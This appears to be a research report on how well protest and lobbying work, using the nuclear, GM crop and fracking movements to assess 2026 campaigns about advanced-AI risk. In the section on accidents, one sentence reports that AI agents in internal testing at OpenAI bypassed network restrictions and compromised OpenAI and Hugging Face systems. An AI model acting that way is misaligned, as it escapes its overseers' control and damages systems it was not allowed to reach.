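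The demands of protest and of contacting legislators are hard to compare because they fall on different people. The Michigan campaign paid a firm to place calls, and each constituent gave up a few minutes. Organizers may spend little on a march, but 300 people give up a Saturday, and the students at the lunch counters risked arrest. A comparison of budgets would leave out most of what protesters give up.

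Published protest studies also leave out more failures than the lobbying experiments, which count every legislator assigned to a group, including those who ignored the message. Most of the protest studies examine movements that were already famous, and Gethin and Pons found much weaker effects when they started from a nearly complete list of movements. The published average for protest would therefore probably look better than the average for lobbying even if the two worked equally well.

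### Estimating value for money

*Writing your representatives* estimates the cost of changing a vote's result by sending messages to legislators. Its model multiplies the change in a legislator's support per message by the number of legislators, then by the chance that each extra point of support changes the outcome. To apply this to Congress, it scales up for the larger population and doubles the cost because federal offices are busier. The model implies that about 19,000 messages would give a 1 percent chance of changing the result of a vote in Congress. Including the value of volunteers' time, changing one result would cost about $58 million in Congress and $3.1 million in California.

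The first step is the weakest. The effect in Michigan was about the same at all three levels of calling, so the gain per call depends on which number of calls the model divides by. Twelve points is 0.55 points per call over 22 calls but 0.18 over 65. If one call would have been enough, the gain is 12 points for that call. The model also assumes that members of Congress, who typically received 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week in 2013, respond roughly as state legislators who receive very few do.

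Estimating the value of a protest organization is harder because no experiment measures how much the group raises the chance of a policy. The researcher has to estimate that, along with what the policy is worth and how much of that value would survive later governments. The figures below are invented and assume a group with a budget of £1 million.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
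| Rise in the chance that the policy passes | 1 point | 3 points | 9 points |
| Value of the policy | £100 million | £300 million | £900 million |
| Share of the value that lasts | 10% | 30% | 90% |
| Value per £1 spent | £0.10 | £2.70 | £72.90 |

Each guess in the middle column could be too high or too low by a factor of three, a modest error for questions like these. Together, these errors make the answer uncertain by a factor of more than 700, so a donor can't tell from the calculation whether the group wastes money or is an extraordinary bargain.

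In its assessment of protest organizations, Social Change Lab thought that an accurate model would find the most influential movements at least ten times as cost-effective as a typical one. Any estimate of value depends mostly on policy change, and Social Change Lab was only 40 to 60 percent confident in its conclusion about that.

A critic objected that Social Change Lab had set out to study unusually influential movements, and so had chosen its cases by their outcome. The group replied that it hadn't excluded any study for finding no effect, and that researchers have hardly studied small protests. That means the group didn't hide bad results, but it doesn't make the estimate more useful to donors. If ten organizations spend £1 million each, and one wins a policy worth £30 million while the rest win nothing, the winner returns £30 for each £1 spent, but the ten together return £3. A donor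 who has to choose before anyone has won should expect something closer to the second figure, unless there is a reliable way to spot winners early.

### Using protest and lobbying together

Both kinds of tactic may be more effective together because they affect different stages of policymaking. Suppose again that a march raises the chance of a council hearing from 40 to 60 percent, and that one hearing in five leads to a truck rule. The march then raises the chance of a rule by 4 percentage points. If phone calls to councillors mean that three hearings in ten lead to a rule, the same march adds 6 points.

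| Tactics | Chance of a hearing | Chance that a hearing leads to a rule | Chance of a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| March only | 60% | 20% | 12% |
| Calls only | 40% | 30% | 12% |
| Both | 60% | 30% | 18% |

Each tactic adds four points alone, but together they add ten. Consistent with this, Johnson and colleagues found that Congress passed more environmental laws when protest and conventional tactics were both common. But movements probably use every tactic at once when they expect to win, so the laws might have passed anyway.

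The closest thing to a randomized test combined organizing with pressure on local officials and did not include protest. Magee describes a trial in 15 communities in rural Minnesota and Wisconsin that aimed to stop shops and bars from selling alcohol to young people. Over two and a half years, organizers held 1,518 one-to-one meetings, recruited 2,415 residents and urged local officials and businesses to change their rules. Alcohol sellers became significantly less likely to serve young people. In a later trial in the Cherokee Nation in Oklahoma, purchases by buyers who looked young fell by 18 percentage points. The trials show that organizing can change local practice, but not which part of the work mattered. Magee also runs an advocacy organization, and so has an interest in concluding that advocacy works.

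The tactics may also need different messages. In experiments with 101,451 people on an environmental group's email list, Adam Seth Levine and Reuben Kline added a paragraph about how climate change threatened either recipients' food or their health. Both versions raised concern about the environment, but 13 to 15 percent fewer people signed a petition than after the standard email. According to Magee, the researchers think the threats made people feel short of resources and so less willing to give their time. A leaflet about children's lungs might therefore win over shoppers who see the parents' march but work poorly as an email asking members to phone the council.

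## What happened when movements campaigned against nuclear power, GM crops and fracking?

Movements against nuclear power, genetically modified (GM) crops and fracking won bans or long delays in some places and almost nothing in others, although the technology was much the same everywhere. They campaigned about harms that experts disputed or that only a rare accident would cause.

### Nuclear power in four states

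Herbert Kitschelt's *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986) compares the anti-nuclear movements of Sweden, the United States, France and West Germany. Kitschelt classified each state by how open and how strong it was. An open state gives outsiders many ways to get a demand considered, such as several competing parties or a legislature that doesn't simply follow the government. A strong state can carry out its decisions because its administration is centralized, it controls much of the economy and its courts depend on the government. *Political Process Approach* (Honda, 1997), a review of this research, sets out what Kitschelt expected in each state.

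| State | Type | Expected tactics | Expected access to decisions | Expected policy gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Open, strong | Official channels | Much | Much |
| United States | Open, weak | Official channels | Much | Little |
| France | Closed, strong | Confrontation | Little | Little |
| West Germany | Closed, weak | Confrontation | Little | Little |

Events matched these predictions only partly. In Sweden an opponent of nuclear power became prime minister in 1976. After a referendum in 1980, parliament decided to close every reactor by 2010, but it also let the number in operation double from six to twelve. Only two had closed by 2010. In his chapter on Sweden in Kirchhof's *Pathways into and out of Nuclear Power in Western Europe*, Arne Kaijser calls the vote "The Referendum that Preserved Nuclear Power".

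According to Williams, in *Anti-Nuclear Protest in America*, some American opponents of nuclear power put moratoria on state ballots and intervened in licensing hearings, while others took nonviolent direct action at the plants. Opponents rarely won their lawsuits outright. Kitschelt notes that no appeals court in the United States or West Germany had permanently revoked a licence to build or run a nuclear plant. But legal challenges caused delays, which were expensive. A company that has borrowed $2 billion at 12 percent to build half a reactor pays $240 million in interest for each year of delay.

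American electricity companies ordered no new reactors for about three decades after 1978, and cancelled more than 100 earlier orders. The decline began before the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. Demand for electricity had grown more slowly than the companies expected, and construction costs had soared, partly because of stricter safety rules. The movement probably added to those costs, but it is hard to say by how much. Giugni found no regular effect of antinuclear protest on American policy, perhaps partly because delays at particular sites may not show up in national figures.

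The accident did give local governments a new veto. Regulators began to require emergency plans for the area around each plant, and Suffolk County, New York, refused to take part in one for the Shoreham plant. The owner finished the reactor for about $6 billion but never ran it commercially. About 15,000 people had demonstrated at Shoreham in 1979, and they may have influenced the county, but demonstrators elsewhere had no such veto.

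France and West Germany offer the clearest comparison. Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* reports that French protest was as widespread and intense as protest elsewhere, but that protesters could not reach policymakers through the courts, parties or local governments. In West Germany, courts could delay a plant and state governments could refuse to license it. French activists helped Germans occupy the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in 1975, and the authorities eventually abandoned the plant. Similar tactics, used partly by the same people, achieved much less in France. This suggests that having institutions able to block a plant mattered more than the choice of tactics.

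Honda reports objections that Kitschelt's scheme treats each state as fixed, so it can't explain why a movement grows or fades, and that it explains what movements do better than what governments decide. *Political Frames and Legal Activity*, a study of the same four countries, found considerable antinuclear litigation in France as well as in West Germany and the United States, so French activists did not rely on confrontation alone.

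Kitschelt addressed one rival explanation, that France protected its nuclear programme because it lacked strong oil companies of its own. He replied that Sweden and West Germany also had weak energy industries, yet both retreated from a full commitment to nuclear power. But he compared only four countries, each with a different type of state, so anything else unusual about France could also explain the French result.

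### Why accidents alone did not decide the outcome

On April 26, 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and the wind carried radioactive material across Europe. Koopmans and Duyvendak (1995), in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, used newspaper reports to count protests in four countries before and after the accident. Protest rose sharply only in West Germany. Participation rose more modestly in Switzerland, while protest barely changed in France and the Netherlands.

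Differences in radiation don't explain this well, because radiation levels varied greatly within each country and nobody could measure them reliably in the first weeks. Officials on the German side of one Rhine bridge kept children off the grass, while officials on the French side said that lettuces very similar to those on the German side were harmless.

Koopmans and Duyvendak point instead to the state of each movement before the Chernobyl accident. Less than a month earlier, 80,000 Germans had demonstrated against a plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel at Wackersdorf, in Bavaria. The German movement had an organization, a target and the support of the main opposition party. German state and local governments also contradicted the federal government's assurances about safety. The French movement had shrunk since 1981, when the Socialists took office and continued the nuclear programme they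 had promised to change.

But this explains protest, not policy. In the Netherlands the accident came just before a national election, and the government quickly postponed its decision on two new reactors. Only a few dozen people attended the rallies that followed. The accident and the approaching election seem to have led to the postponement with almost no protest at the time, although earlier campaigns had helped make the reactors controversial.

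Koopmans and Duyvendak then compared eight countries' nuclear plans with the results. The table also shows public opinion, where a positive number means more people found the risks of nuclear power unacceptable than found it worthwhile.

| Country | Planned nuclear share of electricity (1974 plan) | Actual share, 1988 | Opinion, 1978 | Opinion, 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 68% | 70% | +2 | −3 |
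| Belgium | 50% | 66% | +12 | +6 |
| Switzerland | 44% | 37% | −2 | +10 |
| West Germany | 47% | 34% | +11 | +19 |
| United Kingdom | 43% | 19% | −32 | +1 |
| Netherlands | 43% | 5% | +26 | +27 |
| Italy | 43% | 0% | −24 | +46 |
| Denmark | 23% | 0% | −3 | +49 |

The Swiss opinion figures come from referendums in 1979 and 1990. In 1978 the French and Belgians were more hostile to nuclear power than the Italians and Danes, yet France and Belgium built more of it than they had planned, and Italy and Denmark ended up with none. Koopmans and Duyvendak conclude that opinion followed the movements' victories. They think people who could not stop nuclear power came to accept it, while people who saw it abandoned took that as proof that it was dangerous.

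That fits France better than Italy. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum in November 1987, a year and a half after Chernobyl, and the government then closed the plants. Opinion there probably changed first, though two surveys nine years apart aren't enough to establish the order of events. Britain's programme shrank without a strong movement, and the industry's own problems caused many of the delays.

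Crowd size predicts these outcomes poorly. Between 1975 and 1989, about 26,000 people per million inhabitants took part in antinuclear protests in West Germany, 24,000 in Switzerland, 15,000 in the Netherlands and 9,000 in France. The Dutch stopped almost all planned nuclear expansion with far fewer protesters per million than the Germans. Koopmans and Duyvendak suggest that partial success keeps a movement going because protesters still have a target and some hope of winning. If so, a movement's size is partly a result of its success.

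Wider comparisons also suggest that no single factor is enough. Kolb, in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, studied 18 wealthy countries before Chernobyl and found that a movement's influence depended on public opinion, conflict among political elites, institutions and how achievable its goal was. Different goals also required different conditions. The Dutch movement, for example, blocked new reactors but couldn't close the two already running. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy*, a survey of Western Europe, concludes that neither a critical public nor sizeable protest is enough to turn policy against nuclear power.

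Countries again responded differently after the nuclear accident at Fukushima, Japan, in March 2011. Germany's government, which had extended its reactors' lives a few months earlier, shut eight of the 17 and set dates for closing the rest. It made these decisions after huge demonstrations, and shortly before and after an election that put a Green in charge of the state where Wyhl lies. Britain and France kept their programmes.

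Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, but several other countries have since moved toward nuclear power. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025. That year Italy's cabinet approved a bill to bring nuclear power back, and the Swiss government proposed lifting a ban on new plants. Sweden's government now wants new reactors, and France plans at least six. Large electricity buyers have also begun to help the industry. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island had closed because it was unprofitable, and in 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy its power for 20 years so that the owner could restart it.

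### GM crops in Europe and the United States

GM soybeans from the United States began arriving in Europe in 1996, unlabeled and mixed with ordinary ones. In March of that year, the British government had admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef, after years of official assurances that it was safe. Though unrelated to GM crops, the beef crisis left Europeans with little reason to trust regulators who said a new food was harmless.

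Campaigners such as Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth pressed supermarkets to drop GM ingredients. Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, removed them from its own-brand products in 1998, and most of its larger rivals followed within about a year. Unilever and Nestlé then made similar promises for their British products. Supermarkets could switch fairly cheaply because they controlled their own-brand recipes and could order other ingredients. Keeping GM ingredients offered them almost no benefit, since the first GM crops mainly helped farmers, and they risked losing customers to shops that had dropped them. By Luders's comparison of costs, supermarkets had very little reason to resist.

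Supermarkets acted against GM food before they had lost many customers. Two British chains had sold a clearly labelled GM tomato purée since 1996, and it sold well until the controversy grew. The campaign seems to have worked mostly through retailers' fears, so looking only at lost sales would miss its effect. The sociologist Rachel Schurman similarly attributes much of the movement's success to the structure of the food industry.

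The movement against GM crops could also influence policy through the EU's approval process. National governments had to vote on each new GM crop, and a minority of them could block approval. In June 1999 five governments said they would do so until the EU had stricter rules, and the EU approved no new GM crops or foods between 1998 and 2004. It then required labels on food with more than 0.9 percent GM content. In 2015 it allowed countries to ban GM cultivation on their own territory, and more than half did.

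Activists also destroyed trial crops and blocked ships. These actions brought publicity, but it is hard to tell whether they added much to the pressure from retailers and governments. The movement won much less on animal feed, which shoppers don't see. European farmers still import large quantities of GM soy, and the law doesn't require labels on milk or meat from animals that eat it.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration had decided in 1992 that GM foods generally needed no special approval or label, so campaigners had no vote to block. By 1999, American farmers were planting GM seed on about half of their soybean land, which gave the technology many defenders. The United States also hadn't had a food scandal like Britain's.

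American campaigners against GM crops won where a few large buyers could refuse a crop. McDonald's and other companies rejected GM potatoes, and the seed company Monsanto stopped selling them in 2001. Monsanto shelved GM wheat in 2004 after foreign buyers said they wouldn't take it. Corn and soy were harder to stop because farmers had already adopted them and food companies used them in thousands of products.

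In 2000, campaigners paid for laboratory tests that found StarLink, a GM corn approved only for animals, had accidentally ended up in taco shells. Companies recalled hundreds of products and StarLink disappeared from the market, but the general rules on GM crops stayed the same. Campaigners later turned to the states. Vermont's GM labelling law took effect in July 2016, but opponents had taken the issue to Congress, which replaced it within weeks with a weaker national law.

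Some European victories are now weakening too. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that plants made by gene editing, which can alter a plant's existing genes without adding foreign ones, fell under the strict GM rules. The European Commission proposed loosening the rules in 2023. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and national governments agreed on a text that would treat many edited plants like conventional ones, if ordinary breeding could have produced the same changes. It would require labels on the seed but not on food. Older kinds of GM crop and plants edited to tolerate weedkillers would stay under the stricter rules.

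### Fracking, film screenings and town bans

Fracking, short for hydraulic fracturing, releases gas by pumping water, sand and chemicals into rock under high pressure. In 2010 the American television channel HBO broadcast *Gasland*, a documentary in which residents near gas wells set fire to their tap water. In *No Fracking Way!*, Vasi, Walker and colleagues (2015) studied how the film affected public debate and local politics.

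Internet searches and newspaper articles about fracking increased when HBO showed the film and again when it received an Oscar nomination. After both events, tweets about fracking mentioned water more often, but newspaper articles mentioned it less. The film therefore seems to have spread its message about water mainly outside the press. Because everyone could see the broadcast, this part of the study had no comparison group.

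The local evidence is stronger. The study covered 3,322 cities and towns in New York, Pennsylvania, Ohio and West Virginia from July 2010 to May 2013. Towns within five miles of a documentary screening held more anti-fracking events, especially on the day of the screening and in the following two months. The effect had mostly faded after four months. Towns with more of these events were then more likely to ban fracking.

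Local residents who organized a screening were probably already worried, so a screening could be a sign of opposition as well as a cause of it. The study partly addressed this by matching towns that had screenings with similar towns that didn't, and the effect on events remained.

They also conclude that screenings led to bans by producing protest, but the evidence for that step is thin. Accounting for anti-fracking events reduced the estimated link between screenings and bans by only about a fifth, from 0.63 to 0.51 on the model's scale, though the link was no longer statistically significant. Most of the link could have another explanation, such as councillors watching the film. The study also counted events on an activist website's calendar rather than the people who came, so it can't show whether larger crowds had more effect.

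Towns were more likely to adopt a ban if they had higher incomes, more nonprofits of all kinds, and nearby towns that had already adopted one. The number of environmental groups made no clear difference. The rate of bans was about a fifth lower for each extra percentage point of unemployment, probably because poorer towns wanted the jobs.

Known cases of water contamination within five miles had no significant effect on protests or bans, though the estimate for bans is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect. Towns near more wells held slightly fewer protests, perhaps because residents had leased their land to gas companies and signed nondisclosure agreements. As with Chernobyl, being close to the danger didn't reliably produce opposition.

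A town's fracking ban could stand only if the state allowed it. New York's highest court upheld local bans in June 2014, and the state government banned fracking six months later, citing uncertainty about its health effects. Voters in Denton, Texas, approved a ban in November 2014, but the state legislature overrode it in May 2015. Courts in Ohio and Colorado also ruled against local restrictions. These towns had all organized successfully, so their results differed mostly because their states left them different powers.

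An accident can matter when regulators have already agreed to watch for it, as happened with fracking in Britain. In 2016 the national government overruled Lancashire's county council and approved fracking near Blackpool. Protesters demonstrated at the site for years without stopping it. In August 2019 fracking there caused a magnitude 2.9 earthquake, and in November, weeks before a general election, the government suspended fracking in England. Liz Truss's government lifted the suspension for a few weeks in 2022, but it has otherwise stayed in force.

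Commercial buyers played little part in the disputes over fracking. Gas from a fracked well mixes with other gas in the pipeline, so a household can't refuse it the way a supermarket could refuse GM soy.

### What the comparisons cannot show

Researchers have mostly compared a few countries that differ in many ways. Europe and the United States had different regulators, retailers, farmers and food scandals, and two cases are too few to show how much each of these contributed to the GM campaign's success. Countries also influence one another, as the neighbouring towns did over fracking, so eight countries provide less evidence than eight independent cases would.

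Researchers pay more attention to movements that won something. All five countries in Kirchhof's book decided at some point to phase out nuclear power or do without it, and the book leaves out France and Britain. Kolb criticizes earlier research for using too few cases and favouring strong or successful movements. Vasi and colleagues acknowledge that hundreds of political documentaries appear each year and that most generate little discussion or activism. Choosing nuclear power, GM crops and fracking as cases also favours large movements, because campaigns that faded, such as many against mobile-phone masts, left less to study.

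Counting new laws can also miss a movement's successes. *A Boolean Analysis of Movement Impact on Nuclear Energy Policy* (2010) points out that movements may prevent policy change. For example, a government may quietly drop a plan for a reactor because it expects opposition, without passing any law.

### Did the movements win good policies?

A successful campaign isn't always beneficial, and people still disagree about whether these three were. Nuclear power produces very little air pollution or carbon dioxide. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that Germany's nuclear plant closures after Fukushima caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mainly because coal plants ran more. Supporters of the phase-out reply that it removed the risk of a catastrophic accident, limited radioactive waste and helped renewable energy grow.

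A large 2016 review by the American National Academies found no substantiated evidence that the GM crops on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. That weakens the argument about food safety, but many opponents also objected to a few companies' control over seeds and to weeds that had become resistant to weedkillers. The review confirmed that resistant weeds were a serious problem.

Gas from fracking has replaced much coal, which is dirtier to burn, although methane leaks reduce the climate benefit. Many towns voted for bans when there was little research on whether wells harmed the health of people living nearby. In 2017 economists led by Janet Currie reported that babies born to mothers living within a kilometre of a fracked well in Pennsylvania were about 25 percent more likely to have a low birth weight. They found little sign of harm beyond three kilometres.

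## Which findings carry over to campaigns about risks from advanced AI?

Since 2023, groups such as PauseAI have held demonstrations about the risks of advanced AI. Many of their members fear that companies will soon build superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than people, and lose control of it. Like the opponents of nuclear power and GM crops, they are campaigning against a harm that experts dispute. But their movement is much smaller than most movements in the research, and few people have yet seen the harm they fear.

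### How large are AI protests?

More than 300 people marched through London on February 28, 2026, according to PauseAI (2026). Its British branch helped organize the march and called it the largest ever protest focused specifically on AI. A demonstration in San Francisco the following month drew nearly 200 people, including academics and former employees of AI laboratories (Tech Newsday, *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause*, 2026).

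On October 20, activists held walkouts in 50 American cities and on college campuses, but KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reported only about two dozen people outside OpenAI. zougla.gr's *Διαδήλωση έξω από τα γραφεία της OpenAI* (2026) reported that about 150 people gathered there on November 14 and that organizers had announced rallies in some 20 cities worldwide. A week later, hundreds marched to Downing Street, according to News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026).

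Gethin and Pons studied 14 waves of American protest. Each drew at least tens of thousands of people, and 13 hardly changed opinions or votes. Organizers therefore have little reason to expect a march of a few hundred people to change national opinion.

Small protests are common, but researchers have hardly studied them. Animal Charity Evaluators, which assesses animal advocacy groups, estimated that protests by three such groups in 2016 had a median of about seven participants. It also estimated that animal advocacy protests in the United States produce at least 200 news stories a year, so even a tiny protest can get some coverage.

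### From 300 protesters to 3,800 votes

The Tea Party study's estimate of 12.59 votes per protester has a confidence interval of about 4 to 21. Multiplying the estimate by the 300 people who marched in London gives 3,777 votes, but that figure would be far too precise even for a Tea Party rally, where 300 people could have brought in anything from 1,200 to 6,300 votes.

Relative to population, the London march was also far below the range of crowd sizes that produced the estimate. On average, the Tea Party rallies drew about 0.16 percent of a county's population, which would be more than 14,000 of London's nine million residents. The march drew about 0.003 percent. The study can't show the effect of a march that small, but the effect per protester is probably smaller, because hardly any residents would read about the march or know somebody who went.

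The Tea Party rallied in hundreds of places on the same day, and its activists spent the 19 months before the election building local groups. Those activists probably won many of the votes included in the estimate of the protesters' effect. Applying that estimate to London assumes that the marchers will do as much work afterwards, and that British voters will respond as American voters did in a midterm election.

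The biggest problem with applying the Tea Party result to AI campaigns is that it assumes voters can choose a candidate who supports the campaign's goals. The study counted votes for the Republicans, who shared the Tea Party's aims. A figure such as 3,777 votes would measure a gain for an AI campaign only if one candidate promised a pause in AI development and another didn't. Animal Charity Evaluators had a similar doubt about animal protests, suspecting that the Tea Party had more influence on the public partly because about 44 percent of Americans were Republicans or leaned that way.

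Even if all these assumptions held, 3,777 votes spread evenly over London's 75 parliamentary constituencies would be about 50 in each, enough to decide only an extremely close contest.

A small group can learn more from the finding that the rallies recruited organizers. The study's estimate of 93 new organizers for every 1,000 extra protesters would give about 28 for a crowd of 300. This figure relies on several of the same assumptions, but the group can check it within weeks by counting how many marchers come to its next meeting.

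### Broad support, low priority

Most Americans want more regulation of AI. In a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65 percent said the government had done too little, including 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans. In a Fox News poll, 40 percent of registered voters called federal action extremely urgent and 37 percent called it very urgent (Balara, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, 2026). Voters also prefer safety rules even if those rules might cause the United States to fall behind China (Change Research, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, 2026).

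AI does much worse when people have to weigh it against other issues. In January, Blue Rose Research (2026) found that it ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen more than any other over the past year. PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026) reported that in the November elections, about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy. That leaves about three in ten for all other issues combined.

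The two kinds of poll don't contradict each other. The Fox News question mentioned only AI, so voters could call it urgent without having to choose it over other issues. According to AI Directory, an Ipsos poll similarly found that more than 60 percent of both Republicans and Democrats wanted regulation and slower development, but experts said AI was not yet an issue that voters brought up first.

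Protest is a promising way to signal public support for AI regulation. Research on environmental laws suggests that protest amplifies public opinion, so it works only if the public already agrees with the protesters. Most people do support AI regulation, and Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026) found that voters favoured it more than non-voters. But a minister who knows that most people want regulation may conclude from a march of 300 that few of them care enough to act.

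Support for "regulation" also doesn't imply support for a pause. A voter who wants labels on AI-generated pictures and one who wants to shut down AI laboratories could both say the government has done too little.

There seems to be no published experiment on how people react to protests about AI. The closest substitute is research on climate protest. Nylund and his colleagues found that a climate blockade made people dislike the activists but not the wider movement, and suggested that people separate the activists from the movement more easily when they know the cause well. Nearly eight in ten Americans in the Annenberg survey had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, but many of them may have heard about chatbots and jobs rather than the risk of losing control of AI. If so, a blockade could be the first thing they learn about the cause, and the reassuring climate result would be a poor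 guide to their reaction.

### Harm that few people have seen

Findings that depend on reporters covering a visible injustice are weak guides for campaigns about risks from advanced AI. Black students who sat at segregated lunch counters were themselves victims of segregation, so a photograph of one waiting for service showed what was wrong. Members of Congress also talked more about civil rights when the police attacked marchers. Protesters can't show superintelligence harming anyone, because nobody has built it. A London marcher admitted that his warning sounded "very crazy and very science fiction", according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*.

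Findings about accidents carry over better. In July 2026, during internal testing at OpenAI, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of its systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The failure was visible, but newspapers had no victims to put on their front pages. Gethin and Pons found that public concern about an issue rose mainly when a shocking event had set off the protests. After Chernobyl, protest rose most in West Germany, where the movement was already organized and had a target. An AI movement that is organized before an accident may similarly be able to use it.

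Opponents of nuclear power could campaign for stricter rules after Three Mile Island because the damage was limited, but the accident that campaigners about advanced AI fear most might leave nobody able to respond.

### Data centres

AI already visibly affects the towns where companies build data centres, large buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. Data centres use a great deal of electricity and often water. In the Annenberg survey, 49 percent of Americans opposed new ones in their area and 21 percent supported them.

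The opposition was larger among people who voted in November 2026. In CBS News' exit polls, big majorities opposed a local data centre nationally and in every closely contested Senate state (*Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026). More than half of voters called data centres a major factor in their vote, though not the most important one. Several candidates had made the issue central to their campaigns, including Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio.

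Most opponents of data centres voted for Democrats, and CBS News concludes that the opposition helped the party. But people who already planned to vote Democratic may have been more likely to dislike data centres, so this doesn't show that the issue won votes. Most Republicans also opposed a data centre in their area, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans, so the issue seems to have changed few Republican votes, or at least too few to show in these figures.

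Unlike an AI laboratory's software, a data centre needs land, power and usually permits, so a local government may be able to refuse it. The research on nuclear plants and fracking is therefore more relevant to data centres than to any other part of AI policy. That includes the finding that a town's ban lasts only if the state lets the town keep the power to ban. But a company refused by one county can build in a neighbouring one, much as abortions moved to neighbouring areas after violence at clinics.

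Blocking data centres might also do little about the risks of superintelligence. In earlier CBS News polling, people's doubts about data centres were about the environment and local resources, and more people expected a data centre to help local tax revenue than to hurt it. If a company recycled its water and paid for new power lines, many residents might drop their opposition and leave the coalition, and the company could still train the same AI system.

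Some organizers are combining opposition to advanced AI with opposition to data centres. At the Denver rally during Colorado's October walkout, the organizer demanded a freeze on AI and a statewide moratorium on data centres, according to Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*. A student organizer in nearby Golden talked about the climate, cheating in exams and computer science graduates' job prospects. These concerns are much easier to see than superintelligence and will probably attract more people, but officials can address each of them without addressing the others.

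### Who could grant the demands?

Belgian politicians responded more to protesters who agreed on what they wanted, and this finding seems likely to apply to AI campaigns. The novelist Robin Sloan joined a San Francisco march on July 11 because it had a precise demand, that the head of every major AI laboratory publicly commit to pausing development of the most advanced models if all the others credibly do the same. He writes in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026) that he would not have joined a march against AI in general.

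Each demonstration has had a fairly clear demand, but the demands have varied.

| Demonstration, 2026 | Main demand | Who could grant it |
|---|---|---|
| London, February | Company heads publicly support a pause | Company heads |
| San Francisco, July | Company heads commit to pause if all the others do | Company heads |
| National walkout, October | A freeze while the public and Congress set rules | Congress |
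| Denver, October | A state moratorium on data centres | State legislature |
| San Francisco, November 14 | A treaty banning superintelligence | The American and Chinese governments |

A politician who followed all five might conclude that the movement wants AI to slow down but not know what to vote for. The variety of requests may also be sensible, since a movement has to ask each audience for something it can provide.

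The July demand also reduces what each company would lose by agreeing. Nashville's stores desegregated together so that no store would lose its white customers to a rival, and AI companies have the same problem. A former software engineer at the November 14 protest said that OpenAI would take the lead if only its rival Anthropic slowed down, and that China would if only the United States did. But AI companies compete across borders and can't easily see whether a rival has stopped training a model, whereas the Nashville stores were in one city and could check each other's lunch counters.

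The pledge may mean little, because a company head who thinks some rival will always refuse can promise a conditional pause and expect never to carry it out. The movement would then have won its stated demand without changing what any laboratory does.

Forcing a company to pause alone would take far more disruption than the movement can cause at present. Suppose a six-month pause would cost a company $10 billion if its rivals continued and $1 billion if they all stopped. A campaign that cost it $10 million in lost customers and delays would have almost no effect on its decision in either case, and a protest by two dozen people outside its offices costs it much less than that. The laboratories are what Luders calls resisters, because conceding would cost them far more than the disruption does.

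Companies are more vulnerable to pressure from investors and customers. Africanews' *US* (2026) describes a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco offices soon after the company first sold shares to the public. Share prices fell slightly on average when newspapers reported protests against American companies, and they fell further when consumers or workers were involved. AI protesters have mostly been neither so far, and investors had bought Anthropic's shares eagerly. Business customers could have more influence, as supermarkets did over GM food, but they gain much more from AI than supermarkets gained from GM ingredients.

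Holding more than one event may help a campaign. Animal Charity Evaluators cites a study by Chenoweth and Olsen of campaigns against companies in the developing world. Campaigns with only one event won at least part of what they asked for 21 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for those with two or more. Activists are more likely to continue a campaign that is making progress, so the additional events didn't necessarily cause the higher success rate.

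### Experts and deadlines

Movements have won without expert agreement. Opponents of GM crops got them out of British supermarkets although no one had shown that the crops on sale were riskier to eat than others. In West Germany, contradictory advice about radiation after Chernobyl gave people a reason to distrust the government. Disagreement among AI experts is therefore no reason to expect campaigns about AI risk to fail. Some of the warnings about AI come from inside the industry, and Yeni Şafak reports that a United Nations scientific panel has warned that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's capabilities.

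Disagreement among experts matters more when officials write a rule. A legislator who wants to limit dangerous AI has to decide which models the law covers and how inspectors would check them. Experts who agree on the danger may still disagree about both.

The movement may also have little time. One London marcher warned that superintelligence could arrive within one or two years. If he is right, the evidence that organization matters for lasting gains is less useful, because activists in Mississippi spent years gaining control of antipoverty programmes. Lunch-counter sit-ins won within months, but only against shops that were losing money. If he is wrong, repeated predictions of imminent disaster may make people less likely to believe later warnings.

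A movement that needs to act quickly can use other groups' organization. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions founded Irreplaceable, which launched in August 2026 and held a national walkout that October. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners, including the environmental group Sunrise Movement and the trade union National Nurses United. These partners probably helped it hold events in many cities so quickly, though they brought only about two dozen people to OpenAI's office.

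### State bills and the employees' letter

In 2026, states considered AI bills such as Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 813. The marches in London and San Francisco can't have put the California bill on the agenda, because state senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in early 2025, about a year before they took place. The marches could have helped the bill later, but so could the public's existing support for regulation, lobbying by companies and campaigners, and the incidents of that summer.

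To separate these influences, researchers would need to compare states or legislators under different amounts of pressure. The Michigan experiment did this with phone calls, and its results are probably the best guide for campaigns on state AI bills. If Bergan is right that calls have less effect on publicized issues, they would affect an obscure amendment more than a bill already in the national news.

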